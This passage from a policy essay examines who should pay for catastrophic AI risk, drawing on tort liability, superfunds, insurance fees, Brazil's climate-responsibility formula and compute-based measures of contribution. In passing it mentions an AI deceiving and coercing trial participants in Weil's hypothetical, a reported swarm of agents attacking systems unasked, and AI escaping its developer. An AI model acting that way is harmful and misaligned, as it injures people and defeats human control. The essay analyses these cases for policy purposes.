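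Extinction would make it impossible to pay for the harm afterwards. The law professor Weil observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody would be left to sue, and that courts might stop functioning after a much smaller catastrophe. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is morally wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Extinction would be the clearest case of such harm, so a promise to pay for it afterwards couldn't justify imposing the risk.

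### Vermont's climate law as a model for AI

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) takes as its model a climate law that Vermont passed in May 2024. The Commons reports that the law applies to fossil fuel extractors and crude oil refiners to which the state attributes at least one billion tonnes of emissions from 1995 to 2024. These companies are strictly liable for their share of what climate change has cost the state. A company responsible for 2% of the relevant emissions would owe 2% of those costs.

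Frazier would charge AI developers for public costs in a similar way. Suppose a state spends $200 million recovering from cyberattacks over five years, and investigators trace 30% of that cost to advances in AI. The developers would owe $60 million between them. Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it sounds, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models (large models that others build on), and some had more than 100 million monthly users. But these numbers mostly measure the size of a business. A popular chatbot with strong safeguards could cause fewer attacks than an obscure model with none. Frazier would also charge large companies that adopt AI for the unemployment this causes.

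Vermont hasn't yet calculated its own bill. Frazier expected the state to know the total by January 2025, but the Vermont Legislature has set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for the state treasurer's report. The US Chamber of Commerce and the federal government have each sued over the law. VermontBiz's *Judge hears arguments in first court challenge to climate superfund law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a lawyer defending the law called the charge a one-time assessment. The judge had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act* (2026).

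New York passed a similar law, meant to raise $75 billion over 25 years. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge ruled against it, holding that federal law bars states from charging companies for worldwide emissions. *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* (Winters, 2026) reports that another judge blocked the law in September. Vermont's court must follow the same appeals court precedent as the August ruling, but it could decide that the precedent doesn't apply to this kind of law.

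The Supreme Court may settle the matter first. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026) reports that in October the court heard a case in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing energy companies over climate change. According to Winters, the decision could end every state-level attempt to make these companies pay, and may not come until spring 2027.

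The August ruling concerned the states' powers, and the judge did not decide whether the charge was fair to the companies, so the ruling doesn't count against the contributor-pays principle. A superfund for AI faces a more basic difficulty, because a superfund divides past costs. Vermont can cite the floods of July 2023, but a state couldn't calculate a share of the cost of a catastrophe that never happened.

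### Charging developers for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of large disasters when they cause small ones. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their systems do, as people already are if they keep tigers or blast with dynamite. If it appeared that the harm in a case could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, beyond the victims' losses, to cover the risk of a catastrophe too large to insure.

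Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and secretly deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Divided among 100 people, this comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000. Damages of this size make developers account for the full risk only if such cases reliably end up in court. If only one in ten did, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and courts would have to award ten times as much to cover the full risk.

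The method also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in any one case. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With only ten, the limit would be $100 billion. Weil accepts that the method would fail if near misses were rare, and that regulators might then have to approve systems in advance.

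Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates would vary widely, and that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and a jury would at least have seen how the system failed.

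The 100 trial participants would receive $2 billion for a danger that threatened far more people, which is odd if the purpose is to pay people what they are owed. But Weil's main aim is to make developers more careful, and that doesn't depend on who receives the money.

### Charging developers in advance

If a disaster may leave nobody to pay or be paid, compensation has to be paid beforehand. Under a proposal called apocalypse insurance, developers would pay everyone whose life they put at risk in return for permission to take the risk. If an AI project had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and each person would accept $1 for that risk, the developer would owe $8 billion. At the same rate, a one-in-1,000 chance would cost $1,000 per person, or $8 trillion, which no company could afford. Developers might pay partly with a claim on the wealth they expect to create,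 but some people would presumably refuse at any price.

This proposal treats exposing people to a risk without paying them as a kind of theft, so it assumes that those people are owed compensation even if the risk never leads to harm and nobody takes precautions against it.

Trout's scheme is closer to the fence. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, so it would keep up as algorithms improve. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey.

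Developers would have a reason to play down the risks, so Trout would use a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the participants predicted. In theory, honest answers then earn the largest reward if most other participants are honest too. The government could also leave out a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

Trout recommends spending some of the fee's revenue on safety research, so developers would help pay for precautions against a danger they create. They would owe the fee even if no harm had occurred. But it applies only to new training runs, so, like the OECD's economic rule, it would charge nothing for past conduct.

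Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would work as well as a carbon tax, because the risk added by a particular decision at an AI company is much harder to measure than the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Trout's survey is an attempt to measure that risk, but its results would still be opinions about events that have never happened.

### Benefits and shared danger

Developers might reply that it is unfair to charge them only for AI's risks, because AI also brings enormous benefits, such as medical treatments. Weil answers that governments can reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Letting companies impose risks for free is a poor substitute, because it also rewards careless companies. Making developers pay would slow AI down mainly where the risks come close to the benefits, which is where Weil thinks developers should be cautious.

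The philosopher Endörfer treats compensation as a compromise for activities that are risky but very useful. Banning them would sacrifice too many benefits, so society allows them on condition that people who suffer harm receive compensation. If this is right, the benefits of AI may be a good reason to permit its development, but they don't remove the duty to compensate the people it harms.

The reply about benefits is stronger when everyone imposes similar risks on everyone else and gains from the arrangement. Most drivers endanger other drivers about as much as others endanger them, so they owe each other little for the risk. The risks from frontier AI are much less mutual. A farmer in a country with no AI industry faces the risk of extinction but imposes none of it. The farmer might still gain a great deal from AI, which would weaken the complaint, but only if the benefits reach people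 like the farmer.

Developers might also say that they bear the danger themselves, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. But people generally think that risking one's own life is morally different from risking someone else's. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, counts it as a problem for utilitarianism that the theory doesn't distinguish the two. Beth could have died in a crash, but that gives Adam no reason to accept the danger. The developers' share of the risk is also tiny. If a company has 5,000 employees and everyone on Earth dies, its staff make up less than one in a million of the dead. Their own exposure gives developers a reason to be careful and makes it less plausible that they don't care about the danger, but other people still have to pay for their own precautions.

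## Who contributed to frontier AI risk and how much

The third premise of the argument for smaller shares is that the leading states and labs created frontier AI risk. The contributor-pays principle divides a burden in proportion to contribution, so to cut shares of a compute cap on this basis, negotiators would need at least a rough number for how much each state or company contributed.

### How Brazil turned emissions into shares of warming

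In May 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed a way to calculate how much each industrialised country had contributed to global warming (UNFCCC, 1997). Under the proposal, these countries would together cut their emissions to 30% below the 1990 level by 2020, and each country's share of the cut would match its share of the warming.

The first step turns emissions into the amount of gas still in the air:

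ρ(t) = C × ∫ e(t′) × exp(−(t − t′)/τ) dt′

Here e is what a country emitted in each past year, τ is the gas's decay time (over a century for carbon dioxide), and C is a constant. Older emissions count for less because more of the gas has gone. The second step turns the gas into warming:

ΔT(t) = β × ∫ ρ(t′) dt′

A gas keeps warming the planet while it stays in the air, so this step adds up its concentration over time. The constant β converts the total into degrees. Brazil chose both constants to match the results of a more detailed climate model. A country's share of responsibility is the warming it caused divided by the warming the whole group caused.

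Britain produced 4.2% of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990 but was responsible for 13.5% of the warming, because it industrialised early. Russia produced 17.5% of the carbon dioxide but was responsible for 10.4% of the warming, and Japan produced 8.4% but was responsible for 3.8%. If the group had to cut emissions by 20% by 2010 and divided the cuts by responsibility for warming, Britain would have to cut its emissions by 63%, the United States by 23% and Japan by 9%.

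A country that exceeded its limit would pay into a fund for climate projects in developing countries. Developing countries that had contributed more to warming would qualify for more of the money, because Brazil wanted to cut emissions where there was most to cut. China would qualify for about 30%. A larger contribution to warming would therefore lower a rich country's limit but increase a poor country's funding.

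The estimates of past emissions were unreliable. Brazil had national data only from 1950, so it projected each country's emissions growth from 1950 to 1973 back to 1840. A country whose emissions grew slowly in those years would get high estimates for the nineteenth century, even if it had burned little coal then. edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to C02 increases* reports that a later evaluation found that the original method was scientifically incorrect and overstated the industrialised countries' contribution. India Environment Portal's *A Brazilian Proposal* reports that China endorsed the idea, while the European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Australia worried about how Brazil had reconstructed past emissions.

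Still, scientists could find and correct such errors, because warming is a physical quantity. Brazil later suggested that an expert group calculate every country's contribution for the 2015 climate agreement.

### Why AI has no such formula

Nobody has a similar formula for AI. Such a formula would have to convert compute into ability, ability into danger, and danger into a probability of catastrophe, and every step is uncertain. The same number of operations can train a weather model or a system that breaks into computer networks. A powerful system with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them.

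Contributions to AI risk may not sum to the total risk. In Brazil's formulas, twice the emissions cause twice the warming, so the countries' shares always sum to 100%. But AI might become dangerous only when a system passes some level of ability. Ten systems just below that level could add almost nothing to the risk, and an eleventh that passes it could add almost all of it. Brazil could also fit its constants to a climate model, and there is no equivalent for AI.

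Another problem is how long a contribution lasts. Brazil's proposal contrasts greenhouse gases, which persist, with river pollution, which soon washes away, so current discharges fairly measure responsibility for it. Contributions to AI risk can be of either kind, since a deleted model is gone but a published method stays available to everyone.

Negotiators would therefore have to choose a proxy, and Brazil warned that each country would favour whichever indicator made it look best. For example, emissions per square kilometre would make the United States look better than Monaco. Brazil's own tables put the 1990 figures at 144 tonnes of carbon for the United States and 10,191 for Monaco.

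### Training compute

The closest counterpart to a country's accumulated emissions is all the compute its developers have used for training. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimates for notable models year by year and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The split between the two is less certain. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but adds that nobody can fully confirm this because American companies have stopped reporting their figures.

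In practice, a measure of cumulative training compute mostly reflects recent training. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the compute used for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. If all training compute grew at that pace, the latest year would account for 76% of everything ever used, and the latest two years for 94%. Early training would therefore add very little to the total, unlike nineteenth-century coal in Britain's cumulative emissions. The measure assigns more responsibility to whoever ran the largest training runs recently, and less to the pioneers whose small experiments in the 2010s showed everyone else what to build.

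Almost all the contributors are still in business, so the objection that the polluters are dead has little force against the contributor-pays principle here. But a debt calculated in one year could be badly out of date two years later.

### Installed chips

Data on chips are better than data on training. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the American share in 2025 at around 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%.

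Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. If a treaty relied on declared holdings, countries would gain by hiding chips.

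Ownership of chips is also a poor guide to who builds dangerous systems. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so they would hardly count as contributors if responsibility were based on ownership. Oracle would be held responsible for many chips that it mainly rents out, and Google and Meta for chips used to choose advertisements and recommend videos. Measuring how much compute each company uses avoids most of these problems. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

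Dividing by population changes the result again. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and 72% of the compute added since 2022, so Neumayer's equal-shares rule would put it 68 percentage points over its equal share. China has about 17% of the people and 10% of that compute, so it would be a creditor, and its share of a cap would go up. But the rule fits only resources to which everyone had an equal claim, and chips are products that companies make and sell.

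### Models, papers and released weights

The gap between the United States and China is smaller when measured by number of models. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. That year OpenAI produced 19, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Since 2014 Google has produced 191, more than twice as many as Meta, which comes second.

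But Epoch AI, which compiles the list, includes models for their historical importance or frequent citation as well as for advancing the state of the art, so a model on the list isn't necessarily dangerous. A small academic model counts as much as one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company could halve its apparent contribution by releasing one large model instead of two smaller ones.

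The United States and China are closer still when measured by published research. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had authors in the United States and 41 had authors in China, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. If negotiators counted all AI papers, China would be well ahead, with 17.8% to America's 7.3%, though 39% of the papers in the database have no identified country. Counting papers captures some contributions that measuring compute doesn't, since one good idea can make every later training run more powerful. But most papers have nothing to do with frontier AI risk, and a dangerous method that a company keeps secret isn't counted. Secrecy is already common, with developers releasing 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

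Released model weights are a more direct source of danger. Once people have copied them, the developer can't withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model best at hacking tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This measure ranks companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek higher as contributors to risk, and ranks OpenAI and Anthropic lower because they mostly sell access to their models without releasing the weights. It also ignores most of the danger from loss of control, because a system could escape its developer without anyone having released it.

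### Suppliers and investors

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If either company didn't exist, frontier AI would be years behind. If we assigned each necessary contributor all of the risk that depended on it, Taiwan and the Netherlands would each get 100%, and the chip designer Nvidia would get all of the risk from the 60% of the world's AI compute that its chips provide. The shares would add up to far more than 100%.

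The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides credit in such cases. Suppose the participants join a project one at a time. Each participant's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival completes the project. If a dangerous system needs one chip maker and any one of five labs, the chip maker completes the project unless it joins first, which happens in one-sixth of the orders. Its share is therefore 5/6, or about 83%, and each lab's share is 1/30, or about 3%.

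The Shapley value is a reasonable measure of how indispensable each participant is, but a strange way to assign responsibility. The labs decide to build the system, while the chip maker sells them a general-purpose tool. Page points out that responsibility for an outcome requires the ability to choose and control one's conduct. TSMC can refuse a customer but has little say over what that customer trains. The Dutch government can decide, through export controls, which countries get ASML's machines. Both have some responsibility, though far less than the Shapley value would assign them.

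Investors have more choice, because many of them fund AI companies knowing what those companies want to build. The Next Web (2026) reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But much of the money spent on AI buys chips, so a treaty that added investment to installed compute would count the same contribution twice. The private investment figures also leave out state funding, which makes China's contribution look smaller than it is.

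The table shows how the United States and China would split a burden under each measure if no other country shared it.

| Measure | United States | China | American part of the burden | Chinese part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | 88% | 12% |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | 93% | 7% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 63% | 38% |
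| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 53% | 47% |
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 96% | 4% |

The United States and China contributed far more than anyone else on nearly every measure, so the third premise is fairly safe as a claim about the two together. It is a much weaker basis for exact shares, since China's part ranges from 4% to 47% depending on the measure. The least bad single measure is probably the compute each developer uses to train and run its most capable models, with a separate amount added for releasing weights. This measure tracks the decisions that create the danger, and cloud companies already keep the records, but it would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

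### Researchers, followers and users

Many AI researchers work outside the country that educated them. Stanford HAI counts about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States and 50,500 in India, in data that exclude China. India had the largest net outflow of any country covered in 2025. It makes more sense to count research where the employer directs it than where the researcher was educated. India arguably contributed to American AI by training researchers, but it paid for their education and then lost their work, so penalizing it for what they did in California would add a second loss. The American advantage may be shrinking, since the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

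DeepSeek's contribution is harder to judge. Training its R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the compute in a state-of-the-art run today. A measure based on compute would assign DeepSeek almost no responsibility, although it came close to the frontier and released the model's weights. Followers need less compute because the leaders have already run the failed experiments and shown what is possible.

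Trout's effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, would correct part of this. If R1's training methods were three times as efficient as an earlier model's, each of its training operations would count three times. DeepSeek would then owe more, but still less than the leaders, which seems right for its training. The danger from releasing the weights would need a separate charge, because it depends on what the model can do and hardly at all on what it cost to train.

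Users contribute too, since their payments and attention help fund the next model. But each user's contribution is tiny, and most have no say in what a company builds. A charge on the company would also reach users through higher prices or fewer services, so a separate charge on users would charge them twice. Their gains from AI fall under the beneficiary-pays principle instead.

### State, company or both

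Page holds states responsible for what people and companies do within their borders. In AI, companies make most of the important decisions, such as what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. But governments can tax, license or forbid this work, and some subsidise it. American export controls on chips show that a government can restrict access to compute. Companies are therefore responsible for what they built, and states for what they encouraged or failed to prevent.

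A treaty that penalises both a state and its companies risks counting the same contribution twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would get 40 units of compute under a cap, and that its companies' contribution justifies a deduction of 10. If the treaty took 10 units from the state and another 10 from the companies' allowances, it would deduct 20 units for one contribution. Instead, the treaty could take 10 units from the state only and let the state divide the loss among its companies according to their contributions. A lab responsible for 70% of the contribution would then lose 7 units, and a company founded last month would lose none. A state that had subsidised the race could take part of the loss out of its own agencies' compute.

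If the treaty reduced only a state's total and the government spread the cut evenly, new companies would lose compute because of what older ones did. If the treaty reduced only companies' shares, they might move abroad or transfer their models to a new firm. Reducing the state's total first and then the shares of the companies responsible avoids both problems, as long as governments pass on the cut.

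Companies that operate in several countries complicate the count. If an American company trains a model in the Gulf, a rule based on where training happens attributes the run to the host country, and a rule based on headquarters attributes it to the United States. Either rule could work, but using both would count the run twice. Existing statistics already assign models to countries in different ways. Stanford HAI can count a model once for each country that its authors work in, while Poleg divides the compute equally between those countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the main organisation.

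Mergers and break-ups need a rule as well. SpaceX has bought xAI, so it would presumably take on xAI's past contribution along with its chips. Brazil faced the same question with Czechoslovakia, and divided Czechoslovakia's past emissions between the two successor states in proportion to what each emitted in 1990.

### Credit for safety research

Brazil's proposal counts net emissions, so a country gets credit for the greenhouse gases it removes from the air, for example by growing forests. Leading labs could ask for similar credit, since they do much of the AI safety research. If one lab finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and gives it to everyone, it has reduced a risk that others created, and a fair account of its contribution to risk should include that.

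A tonne of carbon dioxide removed by a forest cancels a tonne emitted, but nobody knows how many safety papers offset the risk from a training run. Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research. It made models more likely to follow instructions, but also made chatbots good enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. People still disagree about whether it reduced the total risk.

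A lab also shouldn't get credit for making its own products less dangerous. A factory that filters its smoke emits less, and so owes less, but it hasn't removed anyone else's smoke. If a treaty already adjusts for safeguards, as Christoph's multipliers do, giving credit for them would count them twice. Credit should go only to work that other developers can use and that does more to reduce danger than to make AI more capable. Evaluators would have to judge this some years later, once they could see how people had used the results. Until then, funding safety research with grants would be simpler than deducting it from a debt that nobody can measure precisely.

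### If someone else would have built it

A lab might accept all these measurements and still deny that it made a difference, arguing that without it a rival would have built much the same systems a little later. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination, meaning that an outcome has more causes than it needs, so removing any one of them would not change it.

Lawyers often discuss the problem using a case of two fires. Two people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. If that were a defence, neither would be responsible and the owner would get nothing. One solution is to ask whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Each fire passes this test, because each was enough without the other.

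Both fires were real, though, while the lab's replacement is hypothetical, which makes the lab's defence weaker. A person who alone starts a fire isn't excused because someone else was standing nearby with matches. The same reply applies to oil companies, which could each say that a competitor would have sold the oil. Caney's way of charging polluters as a group also avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on what would have happened without any one of them.

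The likely replacement for a leading lab or state is usually another one. OpenAI can argue that Google would have taken its place, and American companies can say the same of Chinese ones. But the argument doesn't work for the whole group unless somebody outside it had the chips, money and researchers to take its place. With over 80% of recent AI compute in the United States and China, it is hard to see who that could have been.

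Replaceability may still affect how much a lab owes. If a rival would have reached the same point six months later, the lab brought the danger forward by six months and left everyone else less time to prepare. The lag of six to seven months between open and closed models is a rough estimate of how far the leaders brought the danger forward, but it is probably too low. Followers catch up quickly partly because they can copy the leaders, and without a leader they might have needed several years.

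A lab could go further and argue that another lab in its place would have been worse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar case for democracies, arguing that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so a race led by them would make catastrophic accidents more likely. If a careful lab replaced a careless one, it lowered the risk and deserves credit, but it would have to show that the careless lab stayed out or slowed down as a result. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all compete at the same time, which suggests that a new lab more often adds a competitor than replaces one.

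## What the developers knew and whether the race excuses them

People are usually not blamed for harm they could not have foreseen. In *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions*, Kingston imagines someone who spits an orange pip off a mountain path and starts a rockslide. If nothing suggested that the slope was unstable, few people would hold the walker morally responsible. The fourth premise of the argument for smaller shares is that the leading states and labs have no adequate excuse. They could plead ignorance, like the walker, or admit that they knew of the danger and say that competition left them no better option.

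### Early emitters and excusable ignorance

Climate philosophers have debated at length whether ignorance excuses past emissions. Bell's *Global Climate Justice, Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance* (2011), quoted in Butt's *Historical Emissions* (2016), states the principle that people who are excusably ignorant of the effects of their actions should not be liable for the resulting costs. Many philosophers think this excuse stopped applying in 1990, when the UN's panel of climate scientists published its first report. Kingston notes that people produced more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before that year, so the excuse would still cover a large share of emissions.

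Zellentin (2015) replies in *Compensation for Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance* that early industrialists had some indication that industry threatened the environment, so they could have known they were starting something they could not fully control or foresee. Zellentin adds that people who infringe others' rights can owe them redress even if they are blameless.

In *Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (2020), García-Portela also doubts that emitters went from ignorance to knowledge in a single year. The chemist Svante Arrhenius described the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, Guy Callendar linked rising temperatures to it in 1938, and President Johnson told Congress in 1965 that burning fossil fuels was changing the atmosphere worldwide. Emitters in those decades may have had good reasons to continue, since the benefits were large and the danger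 uncertain. But they made a choice, and other people can ask them to justify it. Some companies knew more than the public did. Legal Planet's *Fair compensation for climate damage* (2018) points to growing evidence that fossil fuel producers foresaw the risk and decided to do nothing.

### Blame and the duty to put things right

A person can be excused from blame and still have a duty. García-Portela uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be unreasonable to make the driver bear the whole burden of the death, but he would be wrong to simply tell the parents that he was excused and drive off. García-Portela concludes that even blameless emitters owe the victims of climate change an acknowledgement of what they did and a public expression of regret, but leaves open whether they also owe money. The argument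 therefore gives little support for reducing anyone's share of a compute cap.

Butt's argument could justify an actual payment. He distinguishes moral responsibility, or blame, from remedial responsibility, the duty to put a bad situation right. Suppose a company makes a pesticide from either of two substances, X and Y, depending on which is easier to buy. It learns that X makes people ill but goes on using both. Later it turns out that Y, which had passed extensive tests, also makes people ill. The company didn't know about Y, but it can't honestly claim that it would have acted differently if it had. Butt thinks it should compensate both groups of victims.

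Butt is convinced that the industrial powers would have burned their coal anyway, because they were conquering and exploiting other peoples at the time and kept emitting long after the science became clear. Mintz-Woo reports the rebuttal that what emitters did after 1990 is a clue to what they would have done earlier but doesn't settle it. By 1990 whole economies depended on fossil fuels, which made stopping much harder than never starting. Butt acknowledges that governments can respond quickly to new science, as they did in 1987 when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

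### What AI developers knew and when

The warnings about AI began before most of today's leading labs existed. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, and that he wondered whether to work in the field at all.

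By 2023 the warnings were public and frequent. In March, an open letter from industry leaders and others called for a six-month pause in AI development, which didn't happen. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Miotti reports that Amodei told the US Senate that year that AI systems would likely be capable of enabling biological weapons within two to three years. Amodei also estimated a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale disaster that year.

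In 2026 the warnings became more urgent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, describes Amodei's January essay as a warning about imminent risks. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It says there is a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) discussed a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

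Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. These anonymous opinions are evidence of what people inside the companies believed while the work continued, but they don't measure how dangerous the models were.

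Given this record, the leaders of these companies can't plausibly say that they had never heard of the danger. Ignorance would also excuse very little of their contribution. If all training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year, as it did for the most notable models, less than 1% of the training compute used by the end of 2026 would date from before the May 2023 statement. In the climate case, more than half of the emissions date from the corresponding period.

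Compute understates the importance of early research, though. Someone who published a basic method in 2012 probably had little reason to expect a catastrophe. That researcher has a good claim to excusable ignorance, and a stronger one under Butt's test if they left the field once they understood the danger. A company that learned of the danger and then trained ever larger models is more like the pesticide maker.

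Kingston's objections to holding early emitters strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, also have less force here. The law usually reserves strict liability for dangerous or unusual activities, and burning coal was ordinary. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and several of their leaders call doing so dangerous. But Kingston also reports that strict liability usually requires warning people in advance that they will have to pay. Nobody warned AI developers that their training runs might later reduce their share of a compute cap. A treaty could deal with this by counting only contributions after an announced date. Little would be lost, because training after that date would soon outweigh everything before it if compute kept growing at its recent pace.

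### A danger that experts dispute

AI developers know that some experts fear a catastrophe, but not that one will happen. In 1990 the UN's climate panel was certain that human activity was substantially increasing greenhouse gas concentrations, and nobody is that certain about AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) finds no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and says that most experts who warn of extinction don't consider it highly probable. So AI developers today may be closer to the position of oil companies in 1965 than in 1990.

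The dispute doesn't let developers plead ignorance. If an engineer believes that a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing and sends a bus across it, she can't later excuse herself by saying she didn't know it would fall. The leading states and labs might owe a contribution to precautions, and people take precautions against dangers they are unsure of. Uncertainty still affects how much caution was reasonable. A 10% chance of disaster would justify stopping almost any other project, while a one-in-a-billion chance might justify only some extra testing.

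Some developers sincerely think the risk is close to zero. If a treaty excused them for that reason, it would penalize the companies that warned the public and exempt those that dismissed the warnings. Companies would learn to hide their concerns. The negligence test from tort law avoids this because it depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. By 2023, a reasonable developer who dismissed the risk would at least have had to explain why so many well-informed people were wrong.

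Amodei defends carrying on in 2023 on different grounds. He thinks slowing down then would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That may be true of technical research, but researchers could have used the time for other work. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for slowing AI down. Some of the work on those tools, such as finding ways to verify a treaty, didn't have to wait for stronger models.

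### The case for staying in the race

A developer can accept all of this and still argue that stopping would make things worse. If a careful company leaves the race, its rivals keep going, and a less careful one builds the most powerful systems. The danger is at least as great as before, and the people who worried most about safety can no longer influence it. On this view, the careful company has a duty to continue.

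In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, the company would double the risk of disaster from 20% to 40% by stopping alone.

The same reasoning applies between countries. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

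RogerDearnaley assumes the careful company will lead if it stays in. If it has only an even chance of leading, staying gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, halfway between the two figures. RogerDearnaley also assumes the company's presence doesn't make the others hurry. If the extra competition lowers both figures by more than ten percentage points, because everyone has less time for safety, the company should leave. Amodei admits being ahead accelerates the field, though he believes Anthropic has reduced the risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect, so a company that uses this argument is relying mostly on its own assessment of itself.

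Few companies can justify joining the race by claiming to be more careful than their rivals. Each lab may believe that it is the careful one, but they can't all be right, and the least careful lab can't use this excuse.

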